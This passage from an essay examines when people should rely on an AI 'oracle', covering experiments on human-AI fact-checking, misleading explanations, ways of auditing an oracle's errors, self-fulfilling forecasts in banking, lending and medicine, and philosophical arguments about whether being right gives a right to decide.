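| Who judges the statements | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than having people review them all with the AI's help. Showing people the estimate for the doubtful statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

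A fact-checker that is right 73% of the time is far from an oracle, and a wrong judgement cost participants only 35 cents. The answer key was also doubtful, since the researchers reviewed 50 of the statements and disagreed with the key on three and found too little information to judge another three. Those errors probably affected all five arrangements similarly, but they make the exact percentages less reliable.

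### Explanations that persuade without informing

Many designers hope that people will rely on a system more sensibly if it explains its answers. An explanation can help only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong. Cole's two factors meet this condition perfectly, since no wrong pair would have multiplied to the right number. But suppose an oracle that is wrong once in 1,000 answers produces a convincing explanation for 99% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then lower a user's estimate of the chance of error only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,040, though most people would probably feel much more reassured than that.

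Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, found that explanations can both reduce and increase mistaken reliance on an AI. In their online experiment, 200 people estimated prices with an AI's help, and some also saw which features had influenced its recommendation. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer cases of people giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But people who found the system transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more such cases. The study found no comparable effect on how often people accepted right advice. Because the researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, it is less certain that the attitudes caused the errors.

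Language models now often show a chain of thought, the text they generate before an answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this text encourages people to defer to the model for bad reasons. It resembles a person thinking, so readers come to see the model as able to exercise judgement. If they also believe that machines are more objective or intelligent than people, they may let it judge for them. The text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and users often see only a summary written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing".

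The paper makes an argument and reports no new experiments, but it cites some relevant ones. In a study of paediatric care, some participants saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Another study found that people trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones. In experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, lay people became more likely to follow wrong advice when it came with an explanation, while experienced doctors were better at resisting it.

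Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking models for their reasons. That seems too broad, since a doctor who knows the subject can sometimes spot a false step in a model's reasoning. Their suggestion to rely on tested results instead is more convincing. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown their effects on patients. Likewise, a measured error rate on similar cases is better evidence of an oracle's reliability than a fluent account of its reasoning.

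They also cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check its sources. By the checking rule, skipping the sources may be sensible for someone looking up the length of a film, but it is harder to defend for someone looking up a drug dose.

The risk grows as systems become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. These findings are a reason not to treat an oracle's own argument for an answer as a check on that answer. The donations do not show that AI can talk experts out of true beliefs, because deciding to give to charity is not a factual mistake.

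### What the remedies achieve

One remedy for over-reliance is to make people answer before they see the machine's answer. Lack and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that designs which force people to think can reduce over-reliance, though people prefer not to use them. But answering first does not remove the problem. Everyone in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment answered alone first, and confident wrong suggestions still lowered their accuracy. Since nobody saw the suggestion first, the experiment cannot show how much answering alone helped.

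The work of checking an oracle against a person's own answers depends on how accurate the person is. Suppose an oracle that is right 99.9% of the time answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a person whose errors are independent of the oracle's answers them too. If the person is right 70% of the time, they will disagree with the oracle about 300 times, and on average the oracle will be wrong in fewer than one of those cases. A specialist who is right 99% of the time will disagree about 11 times, and the oracle will be wrong in about one of them. Investigating 11 disagreements to find one error is reasonable, but hardly anyone would keep investigating 300. Both people also have to work out all 1,000 answers themselves, which removes most of the reason for having an oracle.

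An office can measure how well a checker works by planting errors. Suppose it plants 50 false answers and the clerk catches 40 of them, along with eight real errors. If the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, those eight are about 80% of the total, so there were about ten real errors and about two got through. With only 50 planted errors, the clerk's true catch rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The method also doesn't measure how well the clerk catches kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant. The office must make sure that none of the false answers reaches a taxpayer.

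Planting errors may also keep people alert. A similar method, showing bursts of frequent targets, worked in visual search but also increased false alarms. If planting errors raised a clerk's catch rate from 20% to 50%, each check would be worth £3 more, using the figures for the £5 check. But if the clerk also began to overturn one more right answer in every 2,000, that would cost £5 per check, which is more than the gain.

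Under-reliance needs different remedies. Showing people how often they and the machine are right did not eliminate it in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Participants saw the correct answer after every statement, beside their own judgement and the AI's estimate, and still gave their own information too much weight. Accuracy was 2.6 points higher when the AI decided the cases it was confident about than when people judged every case with its help. Some institutions will not accept taking decisions away from people, even if accuracy improves.

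Comparing a system's answers with those of a second system is usually the cheapest check, but it is less useful the more errors the two share. Suppose each is wrong on ten answers in 10,000, and they make the same mistake on five of these. They will disagree ten times, and the first will be wrong in five of those cases. A person who settles all ten correctly will cut the first system's errors from ten to five.

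Adding a third system with similar training may not help much, because it is likely to make many of the same five errors. A system that works differently, such as a simple program that applies the tax tables, could catch more of them even if it is less accurate overall. The office can learn how many errors the systems share only by auditing answers on which they agree. With five shared errors in 10,000 answers, it would need about 6,000 audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one, even if the auditors never missed an error.

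## When the answer changes the outcome

An auditor can check an oracle's ruling on last year's tax because the ruling cannot change what the taxpayer owed. Forecasts about people are harder to judge because people can react to them. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up. If a trusted source predicts that a bank will run out of money, customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank may run out. Since these reactions can make a forecast wrong or right, a list of correct forecasts does not show which events would have happened anyway.

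### A forecast that allows for its own effect

As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, showed that a forecast can change what people do and still be correct.

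Let *x* be the announced forecast, written as a share between 0 and 1, and let *f*(*x*) be the share that results once people have heard it. The forecast is correct if *f*(*x*) = *x*. Suppose that *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Then the difference *f*(*x*) − *x* is also continuous. It is at least 0 when *x* = 0 and at most 0 when *x* = 1, because *f*(*x*) always lies between 0 and 1. The difference must therefore equal 0 for some *x*, and that forecast is correct.

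For example, suppose a service forecasts the share of commuters who will cross a river by the bridge instead of the tunnel, and many people avoid whichever they expect to be crowded. If the service announces *x*, a share of 0.8 − 0.6*x* takes the bridge. If it announces 80%, 32% take the bridge, and if it announces 32% the next day, 61% do. But a forecast of 50% comes true even though everyone has heard it, because 0.8 − 0.6*x* equals *x* when *x* is 0.5.

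The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. To announce 50% at the first attempt, the service must know *f*, and therefore how many commuters will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters may never learn this. The continuity that guarantees a correct forecast in a simple model may also not guarantee one in a real economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

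### Three correct forecasts for one bank

Palacio-Vera uses "hermits" for people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers" for people who do the same. Commuters choosing a route are mostly hermits. Depositors in a shaky bank are trackers, because each has more reason to withdraw if the others are about to.

Suppose an oracle announces that a share *x* of depositors will withdraw their money this week, and that the share who then do so is

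*f*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³.

Setting *f*(*x*) equal to *x* and rearranging gives

*x*(2*x* − 1)(*x* − 1) = 0,

so the correct forecasts are 0, 0.5 and 1. The table assumes that the bank can pay out up to 30% of its deposits at short notice.

| Announced share | Share who withdraw | Is the forecast correct? | Does the bank survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 22% | No | Yes |
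| 50% | 50% | Yes | No |
| 70% | 78% | No | No |
| 100% | 100% | Yes | No |

The bank survives if the oracle announces a 0% chance of failure and fails if it announces 100%. Both announcements would be equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

An arbitrary design choice could determine which correct forecast the oracle makes. An obvious way to find a correct forecast is to start with a guess, work out how people would respond, use that response as the next guess, and repeat. With this *f*, any starting guess below 50% leads to 0%, and any guess above it leads to 100%. An engineer who set the starting guess at 60% for no particular reason would cause a bank run. Checking the oracle's answers afterwards would not reveal the problem, because the run would have happened as predicted.

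The oracle's reputation also affects whether its forecast comes true. Suppose that only half the depositors believe it, and the rest leave their money in the bank whatever it announces. A forecast of 100% then produces withdrawals of 50%, so the forecast is wrong, though the bank still fails. The only correct forecast is now 0%. For any other forecast to be correct, at least eight depositors in nine must believe the oracle. An oracle with a spotless record might have enough believers to make its prediction of a total run come true, whereas the same prediction from an unreliable forecaster would turn out wrong.

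### When no announcement can be right

Suppose a woman in a café has decided to order tea if the oracle announces coffee, and coffee if it announces tea. Even if the oracle knows her plan perfectly, it cannot announce her order correctly, so more data or a better model of her mind would not help. The fixed-point theorem does not apply because the forecast must be either tea or coffee, with nothing in between.

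So no oracle that must answer every question aloud can be perfect. A defender of step 1 can fairly reply that such questions lie outside the oracle's domain, but the domain then depends on who is listening. For example, the oracle could tell the waiter what she will order, as long as she doesn't hear the answer.

An oracle that announces probabilities can look well calibrated even when every forecast is wrong. Suppose a customer orders tea whenever the announced chance of tea is 50% or less, and coffee otherwise. Every forecast fails, because announcing 50% or less makes tea certain and announcing more makes coffee certain. But Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who can choose at random between forecasts, and has seen enough reactions, can get as close to calibration as it likes, however people respond. Here the oracle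 could toss a coin each day to choose between announcing 50% and 50.1%. The customer would order tea on about half the days, which matches the average forecast almost exactly. An examiner could detect the failure only by separating the days with a forecast of 50% from the days with 50.1%.

Such forecasts can be calibrated and nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, an event turns out to be one percentage point more likely than announced if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. Mixing forecasts of 50% and just above 50% is right on average, but gives a Brier score of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0% would be off by one point, but the event would then happen only 1% of the time, giving a score of 0.01.

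### Accurate after people react

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The new data then depend on which model is used, which allows two definitions of a good model.

A model is performatively stable if, on the data its use produces, no other model would have a smaller error. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the data that its own use produces.

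Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to loans. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are strong and half are weak. If the lender rated everyone as 50% likely to repay, 70% of the strong applicants and 30% of the weak ones would repay. A higher rating brings a lower interest rate, so each ten-point change in the rating moves the chance of repayment two points in the same direction.

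| Rating for strong and weak applicants | Share of each who repay | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |
| 100% and 100% | 80% and 40% | 0.400 |

A lender who starts with the ratings in the top row and retrains the model on the results will move to 74%, then 74.8%, and settle at 75%, where the model is stable. The ratings now match what happens, so the lender may think they simply describe its customers, although some weak applicants defaulted only because of their ratings.

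The third row has the smallest error even though its ratings are exaggerated. The exaggerated ratings push people towards certain repayment or certain default, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A lender that rewarded its model purely for accuracy would be rewarding it for making weak applicants default more often.

Repayments are highest in the bottom row, where the lender rates everyone as certain to repay. Those ratings are false, and people would probably stop believing them. But the row shows that "optimal" in this literature doesn't necessarily mean best for anyone. By default it means the smallest prediction error, so a designer who cares about repayments has to define the error differently.

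The lender cannot tell from its own records which row it should prefer. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that stability can be judged in hindsight, while optimality depends on what would have happened under a different model. A lender that has only used the 75% and 25% ratings has no data on that.

### Medical models that are accurate and harmful

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital wants to give it to fewer people. Researchers build a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will be alive in six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond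 better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats only the patients whom radiotherapy doesn't help.

Some invented figures show how this affects the model's score. Suppose there are 100 patients in each group.

| | Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After, with only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

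AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC has gone up with twenty more deaths because those deaths widened the survival gap that the model predicts.

A calibration check would reveal a discrepancy, since the model predicted that 40 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 did. But if the hospital then retrained the model on the new data, the forecast would fall to 20% and be correct. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a similar hypothetical case in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A model gives certain transplant patients with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance. The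 transplant patients die without the machines, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%.

Conversely, a good model can look inaccurate because people act on its warnings. If a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse and doctors prevent the collapse, the warning looks like a false alarm. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) makes the same point about epidemic forecasts that lead to drastic public health measures. A hospital that judged its models only by their accuracy in use might keep the radiotherapy model and drop the blood pressure model, even though the blood pressure model saved lives.

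Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it is useless for choosing treatments. If the forecasts still match the outcomes, doctors either are treating the same people as before or have changed treatment only where it makes no difference. So some loss of calibration is a sign that using the model has changed outcomes, for better or worse.

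Their proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. They do not estimate how often real models cause this kind of harm. The risk is plausible, though, because doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients expected to do badly.

Often nobody can tell whether a forecast changed the outcome. If doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts death, the patient will die whether or not the model was right about their chances. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts the prediction as self-fulfilling even if the patient would have died anyway, because it affected how the death came about. The death is not evidence that the model was right, so it should not count towards the model's track record.

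### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to seal the forecast until the event is over. The woman in the café cannot defy a prediction she has not heard, and depositors cannot panic over one. Grunberg and Modigliani called such forecasts private. They are good for testing an oracle, but nobody can act on them in time. We also learn little from a good record of sealed forecasts about what happens when the oracle makes its forecasts public. An oracle might correctly predict in a sealed forecast that 5% of depositors will withdraw, and still cause a run by announcing 100%.

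A hospital can get the benefit of a sealed forecast without hiding it from everyone, by showing the forecasts only to some doctors, chosen at random. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to find out whether a model helps patients. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Such a trial is also impossible for a forecast about a single bank, because there is no comparison group.

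Another remedy is to make forecasts conditional on what people do. In the radiotherapy example, the oracle would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of surviving with treatment and 20% without it, and the others 60% either way. Doctors could then see whom to treat. But a model can learn to make these forecasts reliably only from randomized trials, or from ordinary records if nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. The forecasts are also harder to check, because each patient either has the treatment or doesn't, so one of the two forecasts is never tested.

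*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that when a model learns from its results, outcomes that earlier predictions influenced should be given less weight. This would slow the spiral from 9% to 0%, but it would leave the model less to learn from. If every hospital used the same oracle, there might be hardly any uninfluenced outcomes left.

An oracle could also state the effect of its own announcement. For the bank, it would report that a forecast of no withdrawals and a forecast of a total run would each come true if announced. This is more honest than announcing either forecast alone, but it requires the oracle to know *f*, and the statement is itself an announcement that can affect the outcome. Depositors who learn that a forecast of a run would cause one may well withdraw their money to be safe. The oracle could instead tell the central bank in confidence and let it decide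 what to publish. But the central bank would then be choosing between two outcomes for the depositors without their knowledge, and the oracle's accuracy does not determine who should make that choice.

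## Whether being right gives a right to decide

The central bank in the last example would know exactly what each announcement would do, and would still have to choose for the depositors. Step 4 of the argument, which concerns choices like this, is that if we should believe a source, we should let it decide. But even if the earlier steps succeed, so that the oracle is always right in its domain and everyone has good reason to know it, it doesn't follow that anyone has to obey it.

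### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of going from "I know what should be done" to "I may make you do it" without a principle that connects the two. A doctor may know best which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Under English law, a competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion that would save his life, and the doctor must accept this even if she is certain to be right about what will happen.

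Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. In a 2006 exchange on the website Cato Unbound, Estlund argued against the view that whoever really knows best may make and enforce laws. On that view, whether Catholics have a right to rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism is true. He thinks hardly anyone would accept this, and that the argument is no better when applied to economists.

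Estlund therefore requires that a claim to rule be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, don't qualify. But a mistaken view can qualify, so an atheist's objection to being ruled by the pope counts even if the pope does know God's will.

The economist Bryan Caplan had argued in the same exchange that voters hold systematically biased beliefs about economics. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, he replies to Estlund that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's requirement is circular. If "reasonable" just means popular, the majority wins by definition, but if it doesn't, many of the public's views on economics may not qualify as reasonable either.

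Caplan is right that greater numbers give people no better claim to rule than greater knowledge does. But Estlund's case for elections does not rest on numbers alone. He points out that if only fairness mattered, tossing a coin between the candidates would be as fair as an election and much cheaper. He thinks elections have authority partly because they tend to produce better decisions than a coin would, and because that claim is acceptable to all qualified points of view. His model is the jury. A jailer's private belief that a verdict was wrong does not entitle him to release the prisoner, but he would have little reason to respect a verdict that the jury had reached at random. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses*, Estlund adds that bosses can be legitimate, but not because they know best.

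Caplan asks how wrong a majority can be before its views no longer count as qualified, which is harder to answer. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016) cites several philosophers who doubt that there is a principled way to separate qualified views from the rest.

### When everyone can see that the expert is right

Estlund's requirement keeps experts out of power because reasonable people can doubt them. Highly educated voters, for instance, might share some unnoticed bias whose harm outweighs the benefit of their education. A publicly proven oracle removes this doubt, at least on questions where proof is possible. For example, no reasonable person disputes a chess tablebase's result for an endgame.

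Estlund's own theory might then support the oracle. He argues that people can have a duty to obey an authority they never agreed to if it would have been wrong to refuse, which he calls normative consent. If somebody proposed trial by jury in a society without criminal courts, Estlund thinks it would be wrong to refuse, because juries are reasonably good at telling the guilty from the innocent and this claim is acceptable to every qualified point of view. Somebody might also propose an oracle that everyone can see never convicts an innocent person. If it is wrong to refuse the jury, it is hard to see why people may refuse the oracle in favour of a jury that will convict some innocent people.

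Estlund could answer that a trial has other merits, such as giving the accused a hearing. That may be true, but it is a different objection from saying that reasonable people doubt the expert. His requirement therefore rules out the oracle's authority mainly on questions of value, where people disagree about the right answers and public proof seems impossible.

### The service an authority provides

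The strongest case for letting the oracle decide comes from Joseph Raz, whose account of authority Zagzebski adapted to belief. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers that an authority is normally legitimate if obeying it helps people comply better with reasons they already have. This principle is called the normal justification thesis, and McBride (2011) quotes Raz's full statement of it in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*.

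Suppose twenty farms lie along a river that often floods. Each farmer already has good reason to keep the water off their own fields and their neighbours'. Two farms flood each year when the farmers decide for themselves when to open their sluice gates, and none flood when they follow the oracle's orders. On Raz's account, the oracle's order can bind a farmer who would have preferred to wait an hour, because obeying it helps the farmers do what they already have reason to do.

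A perfect oracle would pass this test more easily than any government could, because nobody could do better by ignoring its orders. But Raz adds other conditions, which *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out. One is that an authority must base its directives on the reasons that apply to the people it directs. An oracle that timed the gates only to suit its owner's factory would fail this condition.

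Another condition is that acting correctly in the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. Raz thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing their own projects and relationships. An oracle might know which of two men would make a woman happier, but if she married on its orders, she would not have chosen her husband. Making the oracle more accurate would not answer this objection, which applies even if the oracle picks the right man.

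Kirby describes this condition as protecting individual autonomy. If it can also matter that people decide something together, a similar condition might protect some political choices, such as whether a town builds a theatre or a swimming pool. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate.

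Kirby also objects that Raz says people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, but it is unclear whether they must actually believe it. Suppose one farmer sincerely distrusts the oracle despite all the evidence. If authority requires belief, the oracle has no authority over him, and his gate may flood everyone else. If it doesn't, he has a duty to obey an order he judges he should ignore, although Raz claims that people under a legitimate authority still rely on their own judgement. Kirby thinks Raz has to give up one claim or the other. Proof of the oracle's reliability would reduce the number of such farmers, but probably not to zero.

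### Advice and orders

The philosopher Stephen Darwall accepts that obeying an expert can be useful but denies that this gives the expert authority. In his example, you would save for retirement most successfully by doing exactly what a financial expert told you. Ignoring her is foolish, but it does not wrong her, and she cannot demand that you account for yourself. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second Person Standpoint* gives the contrasting example of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid, a private who ignores it has in some sense wronged the sergeant and has to answer to him.

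In Richard Marshall's interview *From the Second Person*, Darwall distinguishes being an authority from being someone it would be desirable to treat as one. *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* calls the benefits of obedience reasons "of the wrong kind". They are like a cash prize for believing that it is raining, which may make you want to believe it but is not evidence of rain.

Raz agrees that the financial expert has no authority to give orders, but for a different reason. Once she has told you which fund to choose, you know as much about that choice as she does, so ordering you to choose it would not help you further. McBride points out that this reasoning holds only if you can know that she is the better judge.

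If Raz is right, an oracle cannot gain much authority by answering questions. A farmer who learns that the flood will arrive at 9.40 can act on that without anyone's orders. Raz thinks expertise contributes to practical authority only when combined with something else, such as a need for coordination. All twenty farmers may know when the flood will arrive and still disagree about who should open their gate first. An order can settle that if the farmers expect each other to follow it.

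In *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter (2019) defends expertise as a possible ground of authority. She argues that people can hold themselves accountable to the truth, including truths about what they have reason to do. To explain how an order differs from advice, she borrows David Enoch's idea of triggering a reason. Drivers always have a reason to stop if somebody starts to cross the road, but they need to act on it only when a pedestrian steps out. Similarly, drivers always have a reason to drive on the same side as each other, and a law requiring them to drive on the left turns this into a reason to drive on the left.

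The road example gives expertise less support than Peter suggests, because either side of the road would do and an official could choose by tossing a coin. The sluice gates are a better example, because a badly timed order would flood somebody's farm. Peter also discusses a flight attendant who panics during an emergency and shouts random instructions that happen to get everyone off the plane. She denies that the attendant had legitimate authority, since he did not know what he was doing.

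Peter thinks political questions soon go beyond what experts can settle. Questions about abortion, climate change or social services involve facts and values that are hard to establish, and people can reasonably dispute what the experts say. Laws on such matters can still be legitimate if citizens hold each other to a procedure they have agreed on. This part of her argument depends on uncertainty, so a perfect oracle would weaken it wherever the oracle's answers ended the dispute. The oracle would not affect Darwall's objection, because the sergeant's right to give orders does not depend on knowing more about push-ups than the private does.

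### Obeying without repeating the mistake

Viehoff gives another reason to doubt that experts should rule. An expert's authority is meant to make up for other people's poor judgement, so it is worth having only if those people can obey the expert without relying on that judgement. People who are bad at answering moral questions may be just as bad at recognising who answers them well.

Suppose you are right about 70% of moral questions, and five companies each sell what they call a moral oracle. One is always right and the other four are right 60% of the time. If you choose one at random and obey it, you will be right 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68% of the time, which is slightly worse than using your own judgement. To do better by obeying, you need more than a 25% chance of picking the true oracle. If the false ones were always wrong, you would need more than a 70% chance. You therefore need to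 be better at identifying the true oracle when the false ones are less reliable.

People can check many kinds of expertise that they don't have themselves. Someone who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. But Viehoff argues that you can check somebody's moral judgements only against your own considered view. He allows that if you often reach a quick judgement, think it over, and conclude that your friend was right from the start, you have reason to follow her when you have no time to think.

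That might justify you in following your friend, but a political authority has to bind nearly everyone. Citizens disagree about moral questions even after careful thought, so they will identify different people as experts. They could avoid this by all obeying whoever has some agreed sign of authority, without understanding why the sign matters, as small children obey their parents. Viehoff thinks this would soon go wrong in politics, because power brings rewards, so people would acquire the sign without the expertise and their followers would not notice. With an oracle, the sign might be a product name that stays the same when the company replaces the model.

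Viehoff presents this as an argument about societies like ours, where citizens have no shared way to identify a moral expert. We are supposing that everyone already knows the oracle is right, so the argument does not apply here.

He also separates two claims that people often confuse. One is that citizens must obey an expert because she is an expert, which he rejects for politics. The other is that experts should fill offices whose authority comes from somewhere else. He denies that experts have a right to such offices, but he thinks voters may reasonably take expertise into account. If voters gave an office to an oracle on this basis, people would have to obey the oracle because it held the office.

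### A thousand doses of vaccine

Viehoff mentions a doctor on a plane who tells another passenger how to resuscitate someone having a heart attack. The passenger should do as she says, but only because he already has a duty to help save the person's life. The doctor needs expertise about means, such as how to restart a heart, but no special insight into ends, such as what people owe each other. Similarly, a government's chief scientist may have authority to give instructions about an epidemic if citizens have already taken on a democratic duty to limit infections.

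An example shows how much perfect answers about facts and means can settle. During an epidemic, a town receives 1,000 doses of a vaccine and is considering which of four non-overlapping groups of 1,000 people to vaccinate. The oracle correctly forecasts the results of vaccinating each group, including the effects on people whom its members would otherwise have infected.

| Who gets the doses | Deaths prevented | Years of life saved | Deaths prevented in the poorest district |
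|---|---|---|---|
| Care home residents | 20 | 80 | 2 |
| Bus drivers and shop workers | 8 | 240 | 3 |
| Residents of the poorest district | 12 | 216 | 12 |
| People who have just recovered | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| A lottery among the first three groups | 13 | 179 | 6 |

The forecasts let the council rule out vaccinating people who have just recovered, which is the worst plan on every count. If the council wants to prevent as many deaths as possible, it should vaccinate the care homes, and if it wants to save as many years of life as possible, it should vaccinate the drivers and shop workers. The oracle might also find a better plan that nobody had considered, such as giving twice as many people half a dose each. When yellow fever vaccine ran short in 2016, health workers in Kinshasa gave people a fifth of the usual dose.

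The forecasts do not show which column matters most. Someone can accept every number in the table and still prefer the lottery because it gives everyone the same chance. The choice can also be hidden in a question that sounds factual. "Which plan is most effective?" has no answer until somebody decides what the plan is supposed to achieve.

Real disputes usually involve both facts and goals. In early 2021 Britain gave priority mainly to older people for vaccination, while Indonesia began with health workers and then gave priority to working-age adults. Indonesia chose working-age adults partly because it lacked data on how well its vaccine worked in older people, which an oracle could have supplied. It also hoped to help the economy recover, and the oracle's data could not have shown how much weight that goal deserved.

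### If it is also right about ends

Suppose the oracle is right about ends too, and it tells the mayor to vaccinate the care homes first. Philosophers use the term moral deference for accepting a moral view because somebody else holds it. Many people who would take an expert's word on vaccines find moral deference strange. Robert Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), imagines an app that answers moral questions correctly. He thinks people who relied on it might do the right thing without having the feelings and habits that make a person good.

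In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that we should aim to understand why an action is right as well as know that it is. A mayor who has only the oracle's word cannot explain to a bus driver why the driver has to wait.

Defenders reply that moral deference is ordinary. Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) points out that people ask friends for moral advice, and that this can be sensible when their own interests may be distorting their judgement. A mayor whose mother lives in one of the care homes has this reason to ask someone else.

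Enoch gives a stronger argument in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He argues that when your decision could wrong other people, you should reduce that risk, even if it means relying on someone with better moral judgement. If the mayor rejects the oracle's answer so that she can exercise her own moral understanding, and she gets it wrong, other people will die as a result.

Enoch's argument seems right about what the mayor should do in an emergency. Hills's concern is a good reason for the mayor to ask the oracle for an explanation afterwards. But even if the mayor ought to defer, this shows only that someone who already has the power to decide should listen to the oracle, not that the oracle has authority over the citizens.

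An oracle that is right about ends may also leave some decisions open, because some moral questions may have several acceptable answers. If it is equally reasonable to vaccinate the care homes or to hold a lottery, the oracle's answer will be that either is acceptable, and somebody still has to choose.

The oracle could answer moral questions, including who ought to decide. If Raz is right that some choices belong to the person concerned, the oracle would correctly tell the woman with two suitors that the choice is hers. Anyone who argues that the oracle should decide because it is right about everything must therefore accept that it might answer that someone else should decide.

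### Contesting a decision that is correct

John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government in which computer algorithms organise decisions and limit how people can take part in them. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he worries less about secrecy over personal data than about people being unable to understand the reasons for a decision, which he calls opacity. He argues that a public decision is legitimate only if people can understand and take part in the procedure behind it, and that increasing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

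He rejects the view that only results matter, since a court could then mistreat witnesses whenever this led to more accurate verdicts. He also rejects the view that only procedure matters, because a perfectly respectful process might lead to terrible decisions. A perfect oracle would get the best possible results but might still not treat people properly.

Danaher illustrates opacity with an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. Workers know that this saves room, but they cannot find anything without the system. A general assurance that the system works may be enough in a warehouse, but Danaher thinks it is not enough when a government uses force against its citizens. Citizens need to be able to examine and challenge the factors the system uses, though not every detail of the calculation.

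English juries give no reasons for their verdicts, yet most people accept their authority. This suggests that people can accept a decision without knowing how it was reached. But the accused hears the evidence, can answer it, and can appeal. An oracle that heard nobody and allowed no appeal would lack these protections even if it gave reasons.

People may need a hearing even if the oracle cannot be wrong, because a perfect oracle can still give a bad result if someone enters the wrong information. Suppose an official tells it that a woman owns two houses, when one of them belongs to somebody with the same name. The tax demand follows correctly from what the official entered, and the woman is most likely to notice the mistake. The subpostmasters accused on Horizon's figures needed this kind of hearing. Someone may also want to argue that a rule is unjust, while accepting that the oracle has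 applied it correctly.

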